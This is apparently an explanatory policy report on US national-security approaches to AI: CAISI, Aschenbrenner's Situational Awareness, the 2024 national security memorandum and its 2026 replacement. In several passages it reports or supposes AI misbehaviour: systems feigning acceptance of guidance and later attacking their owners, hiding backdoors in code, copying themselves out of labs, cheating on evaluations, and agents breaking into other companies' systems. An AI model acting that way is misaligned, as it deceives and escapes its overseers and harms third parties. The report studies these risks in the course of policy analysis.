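On 3 June 2025, Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). His reasons were quite different from Kyle's. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said such standards would no longer limit innovators.

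CAISI kept the voluntary testing agreements with AI companies and the job of evaluating their models. Its new duties included guarding American companies against "burdensome" foreign regulation and ensuring American "dominance" of international AI standards. Oduro (2025) noted in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* that the old institute's mission of advancing the science of AI safety with universities and civil society had been lost, and that the new centre is instead the industry's main contact in government.

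CAISI's remit refers to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". "Such as" leaves the list open, but an official in 2025 could easily have read "demonstrable" as excluding the danger of AI escaping control, since the worst version of that danger cannot be demonstrated safely. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, seemed to favour this narrower reading. In July 2025 he said the government had "lost our way" when the old institute ran "x-risk evals", tests for dangers to humanity's survival, according to FedScoop's *Kratsios*.

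Observers disagreed at the time about how much had changed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", as MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carvao (2025), writing in July, saw a shift in focus from long-term risk to speed and competitiveness.

The record since then supports each of them in part. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, as Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on models at OpenAI, was still its head of AI safety, according to Transformer. CAISI also helped write the October definition of a control incident. Yet its official remit, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*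 under the centre's third name, repeats the 2025 list almost word for word and does not mention loss of control.

The centre's standing is also weak. The White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, officials told the centre in June to stop publishing model assessments while they carried out a new executive order, and security officials wanted more say over the testing. The halt was not complete, as the centre has since posted an assessment of a Chinese model, GLM-5.2. On 12 October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would go to work under the president's advisers. Transformer put the British institute's funding at almost six times the American centre's and its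 staff at more than three times. The public British effort is far larger than the American one, though American security agencies may study loss of control in secret.

### Sentences both sides could sign

A hawk would probably understand the slogan "America must keep control of AGI" to mean that America must have AGI and China must not, and would support export controls, guards at the laboratories and fast construction of data centres. An alignment researcher would take it to mean that Americans must be able to correct the system and turn it off, and would want tests before deployment and strict limits on what the system can access.

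The policies of hawks and alignment researchers are mostly compatible until a laboratory has a system that fails a test while a Chinese competitor is close behind. The hawk then thinks a delay would give control of the technology to China, while the researcher thinks going ahead would mean losing control of the system itself.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wrote a sentence in September 2026 that both camps can endorse. CBS News reported that he wanted democracies to keep as large a lead over autocracies as possible, for "the breathing room we need in order to pace effectively". A hawk can endorse the lead and the chip controls that would protect it. An alignment researcher can endorse the breathing room, as time for slower and more careful development. They would disagree once the lead was secure and somebody proposed giving up some of it to slow development. The researcher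 would see that as the purpose of the lead, while the hawk would see America throwing it away.

A third example is the White House accord of 29 September, whose auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. A defence official can read this as quality control, in which the auditor looks for faults and hidden foreign code and the company fixes them before release. An alignment researcher would want the auditor to look for unintended aims that the system might conceal. That would require much deeper access to the model, and it would be of little use unless someone could stop the release.

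### Coalition or confusion

Some advocates use the overlap on purpose. A 2024 essay from the Center for AI Policy addresses readers who want to win the arms race. The author first asks them to protect American laboratories from hackers, then argues that they could also lose because of their own AI. An AI able to do a decade of military research in months would be smarter than its trainers, could pretend to accept their guidance, and might later attack its owner's servers instead of the enemy's. The author compares a misaligned AI to "a missile that explodes while it's still on the launch pad" and proposes strong safety precautions and mandatory outside testing.

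Both sides of the coalition want AI laboratories guarded. Hawks want to stop China from stealing a model. Alignment researchers worry that a thief would run the model without its safeguards, and they also want security because watching for large files leaving a laboratory might catch a model copying itself out, as well as a spy. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, made a similar case to CBS News, arguing that the US and Chinese governments could each reduce the risks for the sake of their own national security, whatever the other did.

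But the missile comparison is weaker than it looks. A missile that explodes on the pad is useless from the first day, whereas a misaligned AI might do excellent work for years, and a hawk would be tempted to use it. The British institute reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, yet customers keep buying frontier models. The essay also treats factual errors, such as confusing North Korea with Italy, as the same problem as hidden aims. An official persuaded by the North Korea example will ask for a more accurate AI. Companies will gladly sell him one, but it may not be any more obedient.

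The essay's claim that it would not matter if China got to misaligned AI first is even harder to accept. Its author also writes that such a system is as likely to hurt its builders' opponents as its builders, so Americans have good reason to care if China builds one.

The case against the shared vocabulary is that people can stop discussing the danger from the system itself without anyone deciding to drop it. Reactions to the renaming of the UK's AI Safety Institute show how easily this can happen, since none of the three passages cited here mentions a model that disobeys. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* presented the change as a shift towards defence against cyberattacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* described the institute as "dedicated" to countering AI cyber threats,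 which was wrong even by the press release. In the *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, interpreted the change as a turn towards military and intelligence uses.

Testing can miss the danger of misalignment in a less visible way. Edwards reported that AI companies often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can measure capabilities relevant to national security. Such a test shows what a model could do for a determined attacker, but not whether it would do the same thing unasked, which is the question behind the second line of British research that Narayan described. A government could test every model's ability to hack and truthfully tell the public that it tests for security, yet never learn how often a model hacks without orders.

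The British institute is a better argument for a coalition than the American one. It took the security label and the defence partnership and still expanded its work on loss of control. A minister had named that danger to Parliament, and the institute had teams dedicated to it with their own funding. The American centre had some of the right people but no instruction to work on loss of control, and the US government published a definition of a control incident only after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

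## Situational Awareness (June 2024): a race for the sake of safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have AGI before its rivals, as hawks do, and wanted people to be able to control it, as alignment researchers do. He had spent a year at OpenAI on its Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he says it was for asking outside experts to comment on a safety document, which the company regarded as a leak. He then published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays, and launched an AGI investment fund alongside it, so he had a financial stake in AGI as well as an insider's reasons for thinking it was close.

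### From trend lines to a weapon

In his first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner measures progress in tenfold increases in "effective compute", the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. He expected two or three tenfold increases in raw computing power between GPT-4 and the end of 2027, and about two more from better algorithms. His best guess was five in total, a 100,000-fold increase. That is roughly the increase from GPT-2, which struggled to write a few coherent sentences, to GPT-4, which did better than most high-school students in exams. He also expected companies to give models memory, tools and more time to think, turning chatbots into something like remote colleagues.

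*Situational Awareness* concluded that AGI was "strikingly plausible" by 2027. It defined AGI as a system that could do all the work of an AI researcher or engineer. It conceded that the error bars were large, since companies were running out of internet text to train on and progress might stall.

In the second step, AI speeds up AI research. A company with one automated researcher can run millions of copies, and Aschenbrenner thought they might get through a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He calls this an intelligence explosion, which would end in superintelligence. He argues in *From AGI to Superintelligence* that automating AI research is enough to cause it, without robots or the automation of other jobs.

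Forethought researchers later simulated such an explosion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They estimated a 57% chance that it would compress at least three years of overall AI progress into one year, and an 18% chance that it would compress at least ten. They count better software as half of overall progress, so Aschenbrenner's decade of algorithmic progress is about five years on their scale, with a probability between 18% and 57%. They warned readers not to trust the exact numbers. On their estimates, his scenario is a serious possibility, but he wrote as if it were closer to the default.

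The third step is military. In the Situational Awareness chapter on China, Aschenbrenner recalls the Gulf War of 1991, when the American-led coalition, with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. If superintelligent researchers did decades of military research in a few years, he reasons, a country one to three years ahead could have the same kind of superiority. He thinks it might even be able to find and disable a rival's nuclear submarines and missile launchers. That last claim goes beyond the Gulf War example, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons and a nuclear rival would need only a few surviving missiles to do terrible damage.

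### The unsolved problem

Developers control the behaviour of current models largely through human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, and training reinforces the ones they liked. In *Superalignment*, Aschenbrenner considers a superhuman system that writes a million lines of code in a programming language it has invented. Raters would not know whether the code contained a hidden way in for hackers, so they could not reward honesty or penalise deceit.

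He believed that researchers could solve this problem. "I am not a doomer", he wrote, and he had argued against proposals to pause AI development. He worried more about new weapons of mass destruction and the wars that might follow. But he also treated loss of control as a separate danger, ranging from a drone swarm exceeding its orders to a "robot rebellion" by systems already running the military. He expected armed forces to install such systems anyway, because any that refused would be at the mercy of rivals that had them. He also expected the promise to keep a human in the loop to be broken, as the old assurance that nobody would connect AI to the internet had been.

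### Two years or two months

Aschenbrenner saw the danger of losing control of AI as a reason for the United States to race, whereas many people who fear that danger want everyone to build AI more slowly. In a close race, he argued, neither side can risk stopping to check its work, so the safest course is for the United States to get far ahead and then use some of the lead for safety.

Aschenbrenner contrasted a two-year lead with a two-month lead. Suppose American researchers are in the middle of the intelligence explosion and a test suggests that their newest system may be deceiving them. They want six months to investigate, a figure he used. A two-year lead would shrink to 18 months, while a two-month lead would become a four-month deficit, and he thought a gap of months might decide who dominated the world. With the shorter lead, he predicted, the United States would "almost certainly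 race, no holds barred", putting speed ahead of safety.

How much a delay helps a rival also depends on what AI the rival has. While Chinese laboratories are still working at an ordinary pace, a six-month American pause gives them six months of ordinary progress. If they have stolen an automated researcher and are making a decade of progress a year, the same pause gives them about five years' worth. Aschenbrenner said this theft was perhaps the scenario that most kept him up at night.

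Besides pausing, the leader could use its lead to shift much of its computing power from making AI more capable to alignment research, or to have its systems work on defences against new weapons.

Aschenbrenner dismissed the obvious alternative to a race, a treaty, as "fanciful". Arms control worked in the 1980s, he argued, because each superpower kept thousands of warheads and cheating could not overturn the balance. With superintelligence, a country that secretly broke a treaty for a few months might win outright. He would offer China a deal only once America was clearly going to win. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of the technology, in return for limits on proliferation and rules on safety.

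China might try to disable American computing clusters before the offer arrives. Aschenbrenner concedes in a footnote that countries will have a strong incentive to disable one another's clusters before one of them gains a permanent lead. The long lead that lets the American project avoid unsafe haste may also make it a more tempting target.

### Who would spend the lead

Nobody has to use a lead for safety. Aschenbrenner himself wrote in 2024 that no AI company had shown much willingness to make significant sacrifices for safety, and he considered their safety committees "pretty meaningless". An American firm two years ahead of every Chinese laboratory may also be only two months ahead of its nearest American competitor, and it will act on the smaller lead.

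This is one reason he expected, and on balance wanted, a government takeover. In *The Project*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the leading companies would merge, more or less voluntarily, into a national effort, perhaps under contracts like those the Pentagon has with Boeing. The government could then make the decisions that competing companies would not. He admitted he was not confident it would be competent.

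A government that took over AGI as a weapon would presumably judge a six-month delay as it would any other weapons delay. Aschenbrenner wanted officials to treat the decision to build each new generation of superintelligence as seriously as the launch of a military operation. He did not say which test result should stop the work or who could overrule an impatient president. His list of what the head of the project must do starts with building AGI fast.

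The Manhattan Project, Aschenbrenner's favourite comparison, is not an encouraging precedent for slowing down once a rival falls behind. Fear of a German bomb had started the project, but work at Los Alamos continued at full speed after Allied investigators concluded, by the end of 1944, that Germany was nowhere near one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was a rare exception in leaving. The war with Japan gave the others a reason to stay, so the case is not a clean test.

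Officials would also have to guess how long their lead was. If intelligence agencies estimated it at two years, give or take a year, a cautious president would plan on one. A hawk who assumed the worst about China would plan on less, and might wrongly conclude that America had no time to spare.

### Waking the rival

Aschenbrenner thought that the Chinese Communist Party had probably not yet grasped what AGI would mean. He called this a "saving grace" because Chinese spies were not yet trying as hard as they could. But he was publicly urging the United States to treat AGI as its most important defence project. If China responded by doing the same, the United States would lose some of the lead that was supposed to give it time for safety.

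His answer is that China will recognise the stakes regardless, because its leaders, like American officials, will see the revenues, the giant data centres and the automation of software engineering. He may well be right, but the timing matters too. If a Chinese crash programme starts a year earlier because Washington announced one, it could shorten a two-year American lead by up to half. A national project is also a clearer signal than a profitable product. Beijing can take high revenues to mean that chatbots sell well, but it would be hard to misread a merger of the leading laboratories under military guard.

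Aschenbrenner described his main claim about the project as a prediction, which would make him a forecaster of the race and not one of its causes. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, argues instead that his story of national rivalry helps to create the dangerous world it describes. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* makes a narrower argument, granting that AGI is coming and will matter for military competition but denying that a government takeover must follow. If that is right, officials can choose whether to sound the alarm, and the belief that a takeover will happen anyway is a poor reason to do it.

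### What better security can buy

In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner argues that none of this matters if China can steal the results. He wants to protect both model weights and "algorithmic secrets", the methods for training better models, which an employee could pass on in an hour's conversation.

Some of the evidence for theft is solid. American prosecutors charged a Google employee who, according to the indictment, copied source code into Apple's Notes app, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Other claims are guesswork. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen saying that China was getting "nightly downloads" of all American AI research, but Andreessen called this his own assumption. In June 2024 Jeremie Harris, whose firm Gladstone AI advises federal agencies and had interviewed insiders at the laboratories, told The Washington Times (2024) that staff were working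 on their laptops in a nearby Starbucks, which is evidence of carelessness but not of theft.

Aschenbrenner's reply to people who say that security slows research is partly that a 10% slowdown would set American laboratories back less than four months over three years, whereas theft might lose them their whole lead. But he uses 10% to illustrate a slowdown that would hurt one company acting alone, and the protection he thinks AGI will need goes much further. It includes data centres cut off from the internet, researchers working in sealed government-style rooms, and several people's approval before any code runs. Security strong enough to stop states would also slow safety research "a lot", according to *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, so researchers would get less done in each month of the lead it protected.

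Security also does not stop a rival from building its own system. Aschenbrenner thought China could make adequate chips and might well outbuild the United States in electricity, since it had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as America has in total. He still believed that secrecy would matter most. He estimated that the algorithmic secrets were worth a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing power, while American chip export controls perhaps tripled China's computing costs. Outsiders cannot easily check the first figure because the companies no longer publish their best methods.

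Aschenbrenner's historical example is from 1940, when Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish measurements showing that graphite could work in a reactor. A German physicist mismeasured graphite and had no correct measurement to compare his with, and the German project turned to heavy water. Historians still argue over how much the error mattered. Even on Aschenbrenner's account, secrecy worked partly because the Germans made a mistake.

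According to an article in War on the Rocks (2025), a national-security website, the laboratories were still critically vulnerable to theft and sabotage in August 2025, and secure data centres would take years to build. In *Security*, a talk on data-centre protection published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a researcher personally estimated that most leading laboratories were between levels two and three on RAND's five-level scale. Level five is for a company that a hostile state has made its top target. If that estimate was about right, companies were heading for the dilemma Aschenbrenner had described. They could press on and risk handing China the result, or wait for better security and risk losing the lead. He wanted a crash programme so that nobody would face that choice, but he did not say what to do if it came too late.

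Peter Jordan, in his *Quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum, also objected that secure laboratories make being first far more valuable, since nobody gains much military advantage by paying to train a model that anyone can steal. Aschenbrenner's case for security still partly answers this, because an easily stolen superintelligence would also end up in North Korea.

### The essay in Washington

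The essay reached political readers within weeks of its release. On 23 June 2024, Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) condensed it into ten takeaways, beginning with the trend lines. A hostile newsletter, *The AI guys meet national security*, had already criticized its "disturbing features".

The best evidence of its wider influence is in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study based on more than 100 interviews, including with intelligence professionals and special forces operators. According to the study, people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before the idea "hit the mainstream" when Aschenbrenner published his "influential manifesto".

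It is much harder to show that he changed a government decision. In November 2024, five months after the essay appeared, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-like programme for AGI. The timing does not prove that the commissioners got the idea from him. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote about the essay on his blog, he could only guess how security officials would react. Claims that the essay privately influenced officials are rumour unless the officials or their papers confirm them.

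### The forecast in late 2026

Aschenbrenner expected AGI by 2027. In late 2026, AI systems were doing a growing share of the work at the companies that build them, but people still directed the research, so his test for AGI, full automation of an AI researcher's job, had not been met. An article in Lawfare had argued that AGI might well be a decade away, which would leave time for safety research and make desperate measures to win a race by 2027 unnecessary. Progress since then makes that time look less certain, though it has not proved Aschenbrenner right.

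His political forecast is easier to judge so far. He expected the mood in Washington to darken around 2026 or 2027 after the first frightening demonstrations, such as AI hacking critical systems on its own. The break-ins of July 2026 came close to that. But by the autumn the government had responded with a voluntary accord and a task force with 120 days to study the matter, and the companies were still competing.

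## The October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI

On 24 October 2024, four months after Aschenbrenner's essay appeared, President Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which officials call NSM-25. It gave American security agencies their first full set of instructions on AI. Biden had commissioned it in an executive order a year earlier, so it was not a response to the essay. CSIS, in *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, judged it by far the most comprehensive statement of American security policy on AI up to then. Such a memorandum binds government agencies but not private companies, and a later president can cancel it.

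A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), limits how the security agencies use AI. Sullivan introduced the memorandum to officers at the National War College in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024). The memorandum also has a classified annex that covers hostile uses of AI, among other subjects.

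### Three aims

Biden wanted the United States to lead the world in developing "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" and its security agencies to use powerful AI "with appropriate safeguards". He also wanted a stable international system for governing the technology.

Under the first aim, Biden told agencies to bring in skilled foreigners, speed up the construction of data centres and power supplies, protect AI companies from spies, and test new models for dangers. The memorandum says that America has historically led in writing tests and standards as well as in inventing things, and that testing would help preserve its lead in AI.

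The second aim concerns the government's own use of AI. The Pentagon and the intelligence director's office had 30 days to set up a working group on buying AI and 210 days to recommend changes to the purchasing rules. Agencies also had to share computing systems where they could, hire more technical staff and follow the framework.

The third aim takes up the least space. The State Department had 120 days to write a strategy for spreading American norms on AI, including guidance on dealing with competitors.

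### What the government would test

Biden made the AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed, the companies' main contact in government for testing. By 22 April 2025, 180 days after the signing, the institute had to "pursue voluntary preliminary testing" of at least two frontier models (general-purpose systems close to the best available) before their release. This task was "subject to private sector cooperation", so the institute would have met the requirement by asking, even if every company had refused.

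The institute had to test whether models could:

- help with offensive hacking
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons
- "autonomously carry out malicious behavior"
- build and release further models with these abilities, without people doing the work

It could add other risks that it identified.

Two of these items are close to what alignment researchers worry about, but both concern capability, so a test for them would not show whether a model would do these things unasked. The item on building other models is also narrower than Aschenbrenner's automated researcher. It covers AI that produces more AI with dangerous abilities, such as hacking. A model that only made all AI research ten times faster would fall outside it unless the institute chose to add that risk.

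The institute also had 180 days to write guidance for developers. The guidance had to cover weapons, automated hacking, harassment, impersonation, ways to prevent misuse, and ways to check that safety measures work. Starting in July 2025, the institute had to send the president a yearly report on its test results and whether its test methods were good enough.

Other agencies had to build classified tests. The National Security Agency (NSA) had until 21 February 2025 to develop a way to measure how much AI systems could accelerate hacking "if misused". The Energy Department, which looks after the nuclear stockpile, had to "seek to develop" similar tests for nuclear and radiological dangers. By April it had to evaluate one frontier model within 30 days of receiving it. It would test the model largely as delivered and, where appropriate, after extra training to bring out abilities the developer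 might have missed or suppressed. The department also had to work with the institute and the Department of Homeland Security to plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats.

If the testers found something alarming, the institute would tell the developer and recommend remedies. The memorandum did not authorize anyone to delay a release.

### Two missing terms

Neither "misalignment" nor "loss of control" appears in the memorandum's public text. The closest language is in its definition of AI safety, which covers harm from "failures, accidents, and unintended behavior of AI models" as well as from malicious use. That definition would include both a model that schemes against its operators and a navigation system that gives wrong directions.

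The memorandum lists nine risks that agencies must manage when they use AI: physical danger, loss of privacy, discrimination, use by people who don't understand the system, secrecy, lack of accountability, leaks of training data, poor performance, and manipulation by enemies. The list does not include AI systems pursuing their own aims. The closest risk is over-reliance, where people stop checking the system's output and can gradually lose control.

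The memorandum told eight agencies to prioritise research on AI safety "as appropriate", and listed interpretability among the topics this research "may include". An agency could satisfy this order by studying how to label synthetic images, which is on the same list.

Sullivan didn't mention loss of control in the speech either, although he told TIME that the government must take "dramatic misalignment" extremely seriously. He told the officers that some experts expected AI to keep "building on" its own abilities and transform the world within the decade, while others thought progress would soon level off, and that policy had to work in either case. A memorandum written for both cases might well avoid language that fits only one. It's also possible that the annex covers loss of control. But an officer who had only the public documents would not have learned that the president's adviser was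 worried about misalignment.

### The provisions for speed

The orders meant to keep America ahead are easiest to judge next to the orders for testing. The verbs are the drafters' own.

| Task | Order | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Test two models before release | Safety institute "shall pursue" this, if companies cooperate | 180 days |
| Test for hacking ability | NSA "shall develop the capability" | 120 days |
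| Test for nuclear dangers | Energy Department "shall seek to develop the capability" | 120 days |
| Bring in AI talent | Three departments "shall each use all available legal authorities" | None |
| Power and data centres | White House chief of staff's office "shall coordinate efforts" on permits | None |
| Protect the AI supply chain | Intelligence agencies and others "shall identify" weak points, then "take all steps" to reduce the risk | 180 days for the list |
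| Buy AI for the military | Pentagon and intelligence director's office "shall establish a working group" | 30 days |

The part of the memorandum on managing risk contains thirteen tasks with a due date, compared with six in the parts on talent, computing and counter-intelligence combined and four in the part on adopting AI. Most of the dated tasks aimed at speed produce a study, a meeting or a recommendation, whereas several of the safety tasks produce a working test. However, only one of the thirteen safety tasks, the test of two models, mentions autonomous malicious behaviour, while five are about biology and chemistry.

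The memorandum uses stronger verbs for measures that promote speed, at least where officials already had the power to act. For example, it tells a department that issues visas to "use all available legal authorities", which is a strong instruction. Its weakest wording on speed is about electricity, where the president couldn't simply order power stations to be built. Sullivan said the country needed to add tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of clean power within a few years.

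The memorandum contains little about chips beyond supply-chain protection and a general commitment to keep developing the world's most sophisticated ones. The export controls that kept advanced chips from China came from other rules. Sullivan also told the officers that the memorandum made threats to the AI industry a top-tier intelligence priority. The public text only gave two White House and intelligence offices 90 days to review the priorities and recommend improvements, so he was either anticipating the result or drawing on the annex.

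The memorandum provided no money for either faster AI development or government testing. Every task depends on "the availability of appropriations", and Sullivan used part of his speech to ask Congress for funds. But development had other sources of money. Departments could use existing authority to invest in AI technology, and Sullivan noted that private firms were planning to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. The government's tests relied on agency budgets and on companies that could refuse to take part.

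### What agencies may not do

The framework bans security agencies from using AI for nine purposes. Most of the bans protect people from the government. Agencies may not, for example, track someone only for exercising constitutional rights, guess a person's religion from biometric data, or let AI make the final decision on an asylum claim. Three of the bans are conditional. Agencies may use AI to read people's emotions if they have a good and lawful reason, such as looking after the health of staff who agree to it. They may use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike if it has passed rigorous tests and trained staff oversee it. They may also circulate intelligence reports based solely on AI if the reports carry a warning.

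The ninth ban is on removing a human "in the loop" from actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This is broader than what Biden and Xi affirmed three weeks later, because it covers the people who supply the president's information, such as an officer in Petrov's position, as well as the decision itself. But the ban applies only to using AI "with the intent or purpose" of removing the human. An agency whose officers stayed at their screens but gradually stopped questioning the software could say it had never intended to remove anyone.

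The framework's list of "high-impact" uses, which agencies may pursue under conditions, is longer than its list of bans. These uses include labelling someone a suspected terrorist, working on dangerous biological or nuclear materials, and operating malicious software that lets AI rewrite code without human oversight in a way that risks unintended results, spreads by itself, or damages critical infrastructure. The last of these is the closest the framework comes to addressing a machine escaping control, and the framework regulates it rather than forbidding it. The framework leaves autonomous weapons to the Pentagon's own directive.

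Agencies had to follow twelve practices before and during any high-impact use. These included weighing the benefits against the risks in writing, testing the system in realistic conditions, getting an independent evaluation where practicable, training operators not to trust the system too much, and continuing to monitor it. If the tests did not show that the system worked and that its risks were under control, the agency "should not use the AI system".

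An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these practices, including testing, for up to a year if following it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", and could then renew the waiver. The officer had to give reasons in writing and notify the president's national security adviser within three days. The Pentagon and the intelligence community had to publish the number of waivers each year. The officer could not waive the nine bans, including the nuclear one.

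### Sullivan's railways

Sullivan told the officers that the United States had to deploy AI in its security agencies faster than its rivals. The country could have the best team, he said, and still lose "because we didn't put it on the field".

Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, argued that the memorandum's safety rules would help the government adopt AI faster. "Uncertainty breeds caution", he said, so officials will be slow to use a system they don't trust, and tests that give them confidence will speed them up. He compared this to early railways, where safety standards let trains run faster.

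This is a reasonable argument for systems that pass. A commander with test results is more likely to use a new targeting aid than one who has only the vendor's assurance. But the argument doesn't cover systems that fail or results that nobody can interpret. In those cases, useful testing will slow adoption. The railway comparison is also awkward because Sullivan was defending voluntary tests, while many American companies put off fitting air brakes and automatic couplers to their freight trains until Congress required them in 1893.

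His two reasons for safety are that foreigners must trust American systems and that confidence speeds adoption. Both are reasons to want a good reputation, and they would still apply if misaligned AI were impossible.

### A race document or a safety document

Many readers saw the memorandum as a response to the global AI race. Castro (2024), in *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, approved of it as proof that Biden took the threat of losing that race seriously. Hanna Dohmen, an analyst quoted in CSET's *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, thought it was partly meant to stop rivals like China from using AI to undermine American competitiveness. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), held on the eve of the speech, officials said the goal was to keep America's edge over rivals while building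 safeguards that uphold its values and preserve public trust.

Others saw the memorandum as putting caution first. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) contrasted its "cautious governance first" approach with that of its replacement. The thirteen dated tasks on risk and the twelve practices support that reading. So does the test for autonomous malicious behaviour, which people who cared only about speed would have had no reason to include.

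The race reading fits better on the question of control over AI itself. The memorandum contains serious safeguards, but most of them guard against people: terrorists who ask a model for a pathogen, spies who steal its weights, and officials who abuse it. In July 2024, more than a dozen civil-society groups had asked the government to include robust safeguards in the memorandum, according to SpaceDaily. They were worried about secrecy, prejudice and privacy, and the framework covers all three at length. That pressure would not have produced a rule about AI systems that disobey.

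The Trump administration complained that the memorandum was too cautious overall. In June 2026 the White House called it "outdated" and said it had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. The charge about suppliers is hard to reconcile with the text, which told officials to buy from a wide range of companies and keep the market competitive, though the Pentagon may not have done so. The charge of bureaucracy is stronger, because chief AI officers, governance boards, yearly inventories and twelve practices would take staff time. By ideology, the White House probably meant the checks for discrimination. But the White House didn't name a system that the rules had delayed, and the framework had left the rules on autonomous weapons unchanged.

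### After January 2025

Trump took office 88 days after Biden signed the memorandum. By then only a few organisational tasks had come due, such as setting up the working group on purchasing. All thirteen dated safety tasks fell to the new administration, the earliest a month into its term. The American Institute of Physics had pointed out in its science-policy bulletin that most of the deadlines would arrive after Biden's term, leaving much of the work to his successor's discretion.

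On his first day back in office, Trump revoked the executive order that had commissioned the memorandum, but he let the memorandum stand for more than sixteen months. The safety institute kept testing models under its new name. Agencies had to report their progress to the president, not to the public, so outsiders can't easily tell which of the other deadlines they met.

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The memorandum doesn't list that guidance, but it almost certainly included the framework, which existed to carry out NSM-25. Trump told agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay" and to secure a "decisive and enduring AI advantage".

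Oddly, the replacement covers keeping AI obedient more fully and directly than Biden's public text does. Security agencies must ensure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Steerability means being able to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what researchers mean by alignment. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Agencies must also prioritise research on all four qualities, subject to funding. But these requirements apply to products that the government buys, not to models that an AI company trains and runs for itself, as the agents in the July break-ins showed a few weeks later.

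Trump also told agencies to ensure that no company could disable or substantially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's approval. This treats control as a matter of who possesses the system. The rule would protect a unit in combat from a supplier that changed its mind, but a supplier that saw its model misbehaving would also need permission to switch it off.

Reactions to the replacement were as divided as those to the original. EPIC, a privacy group, accused the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Rocco, of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the updated military policies and the plans to hire experts in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible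 AI officer, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that Biden had sent frontier models to a civilian body for voluntary testing, while Trump brought testing in-house and made it a condition of contracts. This slightly overstates the contrast, because Biden had also ordered classified testing and made each agency responsible for checking the systems it used. The new memorandum changed the penalty, requiring agencies to seek to cancel contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they may grant waivers of up to a year.

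By late 2026, no part of the October 2024 memorandum was in force as Biden had signed it, and the framework was almost certainly gone too. Voluntary testing of new models continued under a different arrangement. Three days before NSPM-11, Trump had signed an executive order that created a framework for assessing frontier models, according to DeCesare's *What Trump's Frontier Models EO & AI National Security Memo Mean* (2026). Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI* described that regime as also voluntary.

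New rules on AI in national security systems and a revised directive on autonomous weapons were due by 3 September 2026, and standard testing methods a month later. The public text of NSPM-11 doesn't mention nuclear weapons, so the human "in the loop" remains in public law only through the policy statement that Congress put in the 2025 defence act, which a president cannot rescind. NSPM-11 doesn't replace the 2024 memorandum's list of capabilities to test, and its public text doesn't order anyone to find out whether a new model can carry out malicious acts by itself or build other models that can.

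## The US–China commission's call for a Manhattan Project for AGI

On 19 November 2024, less than four weeks after Biden signed his memorandum on AI, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, proposed a much more aggressive plan. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. This was the first of the ten recommendations, out of 32, that the commissioners considered most important.

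### The commissioners

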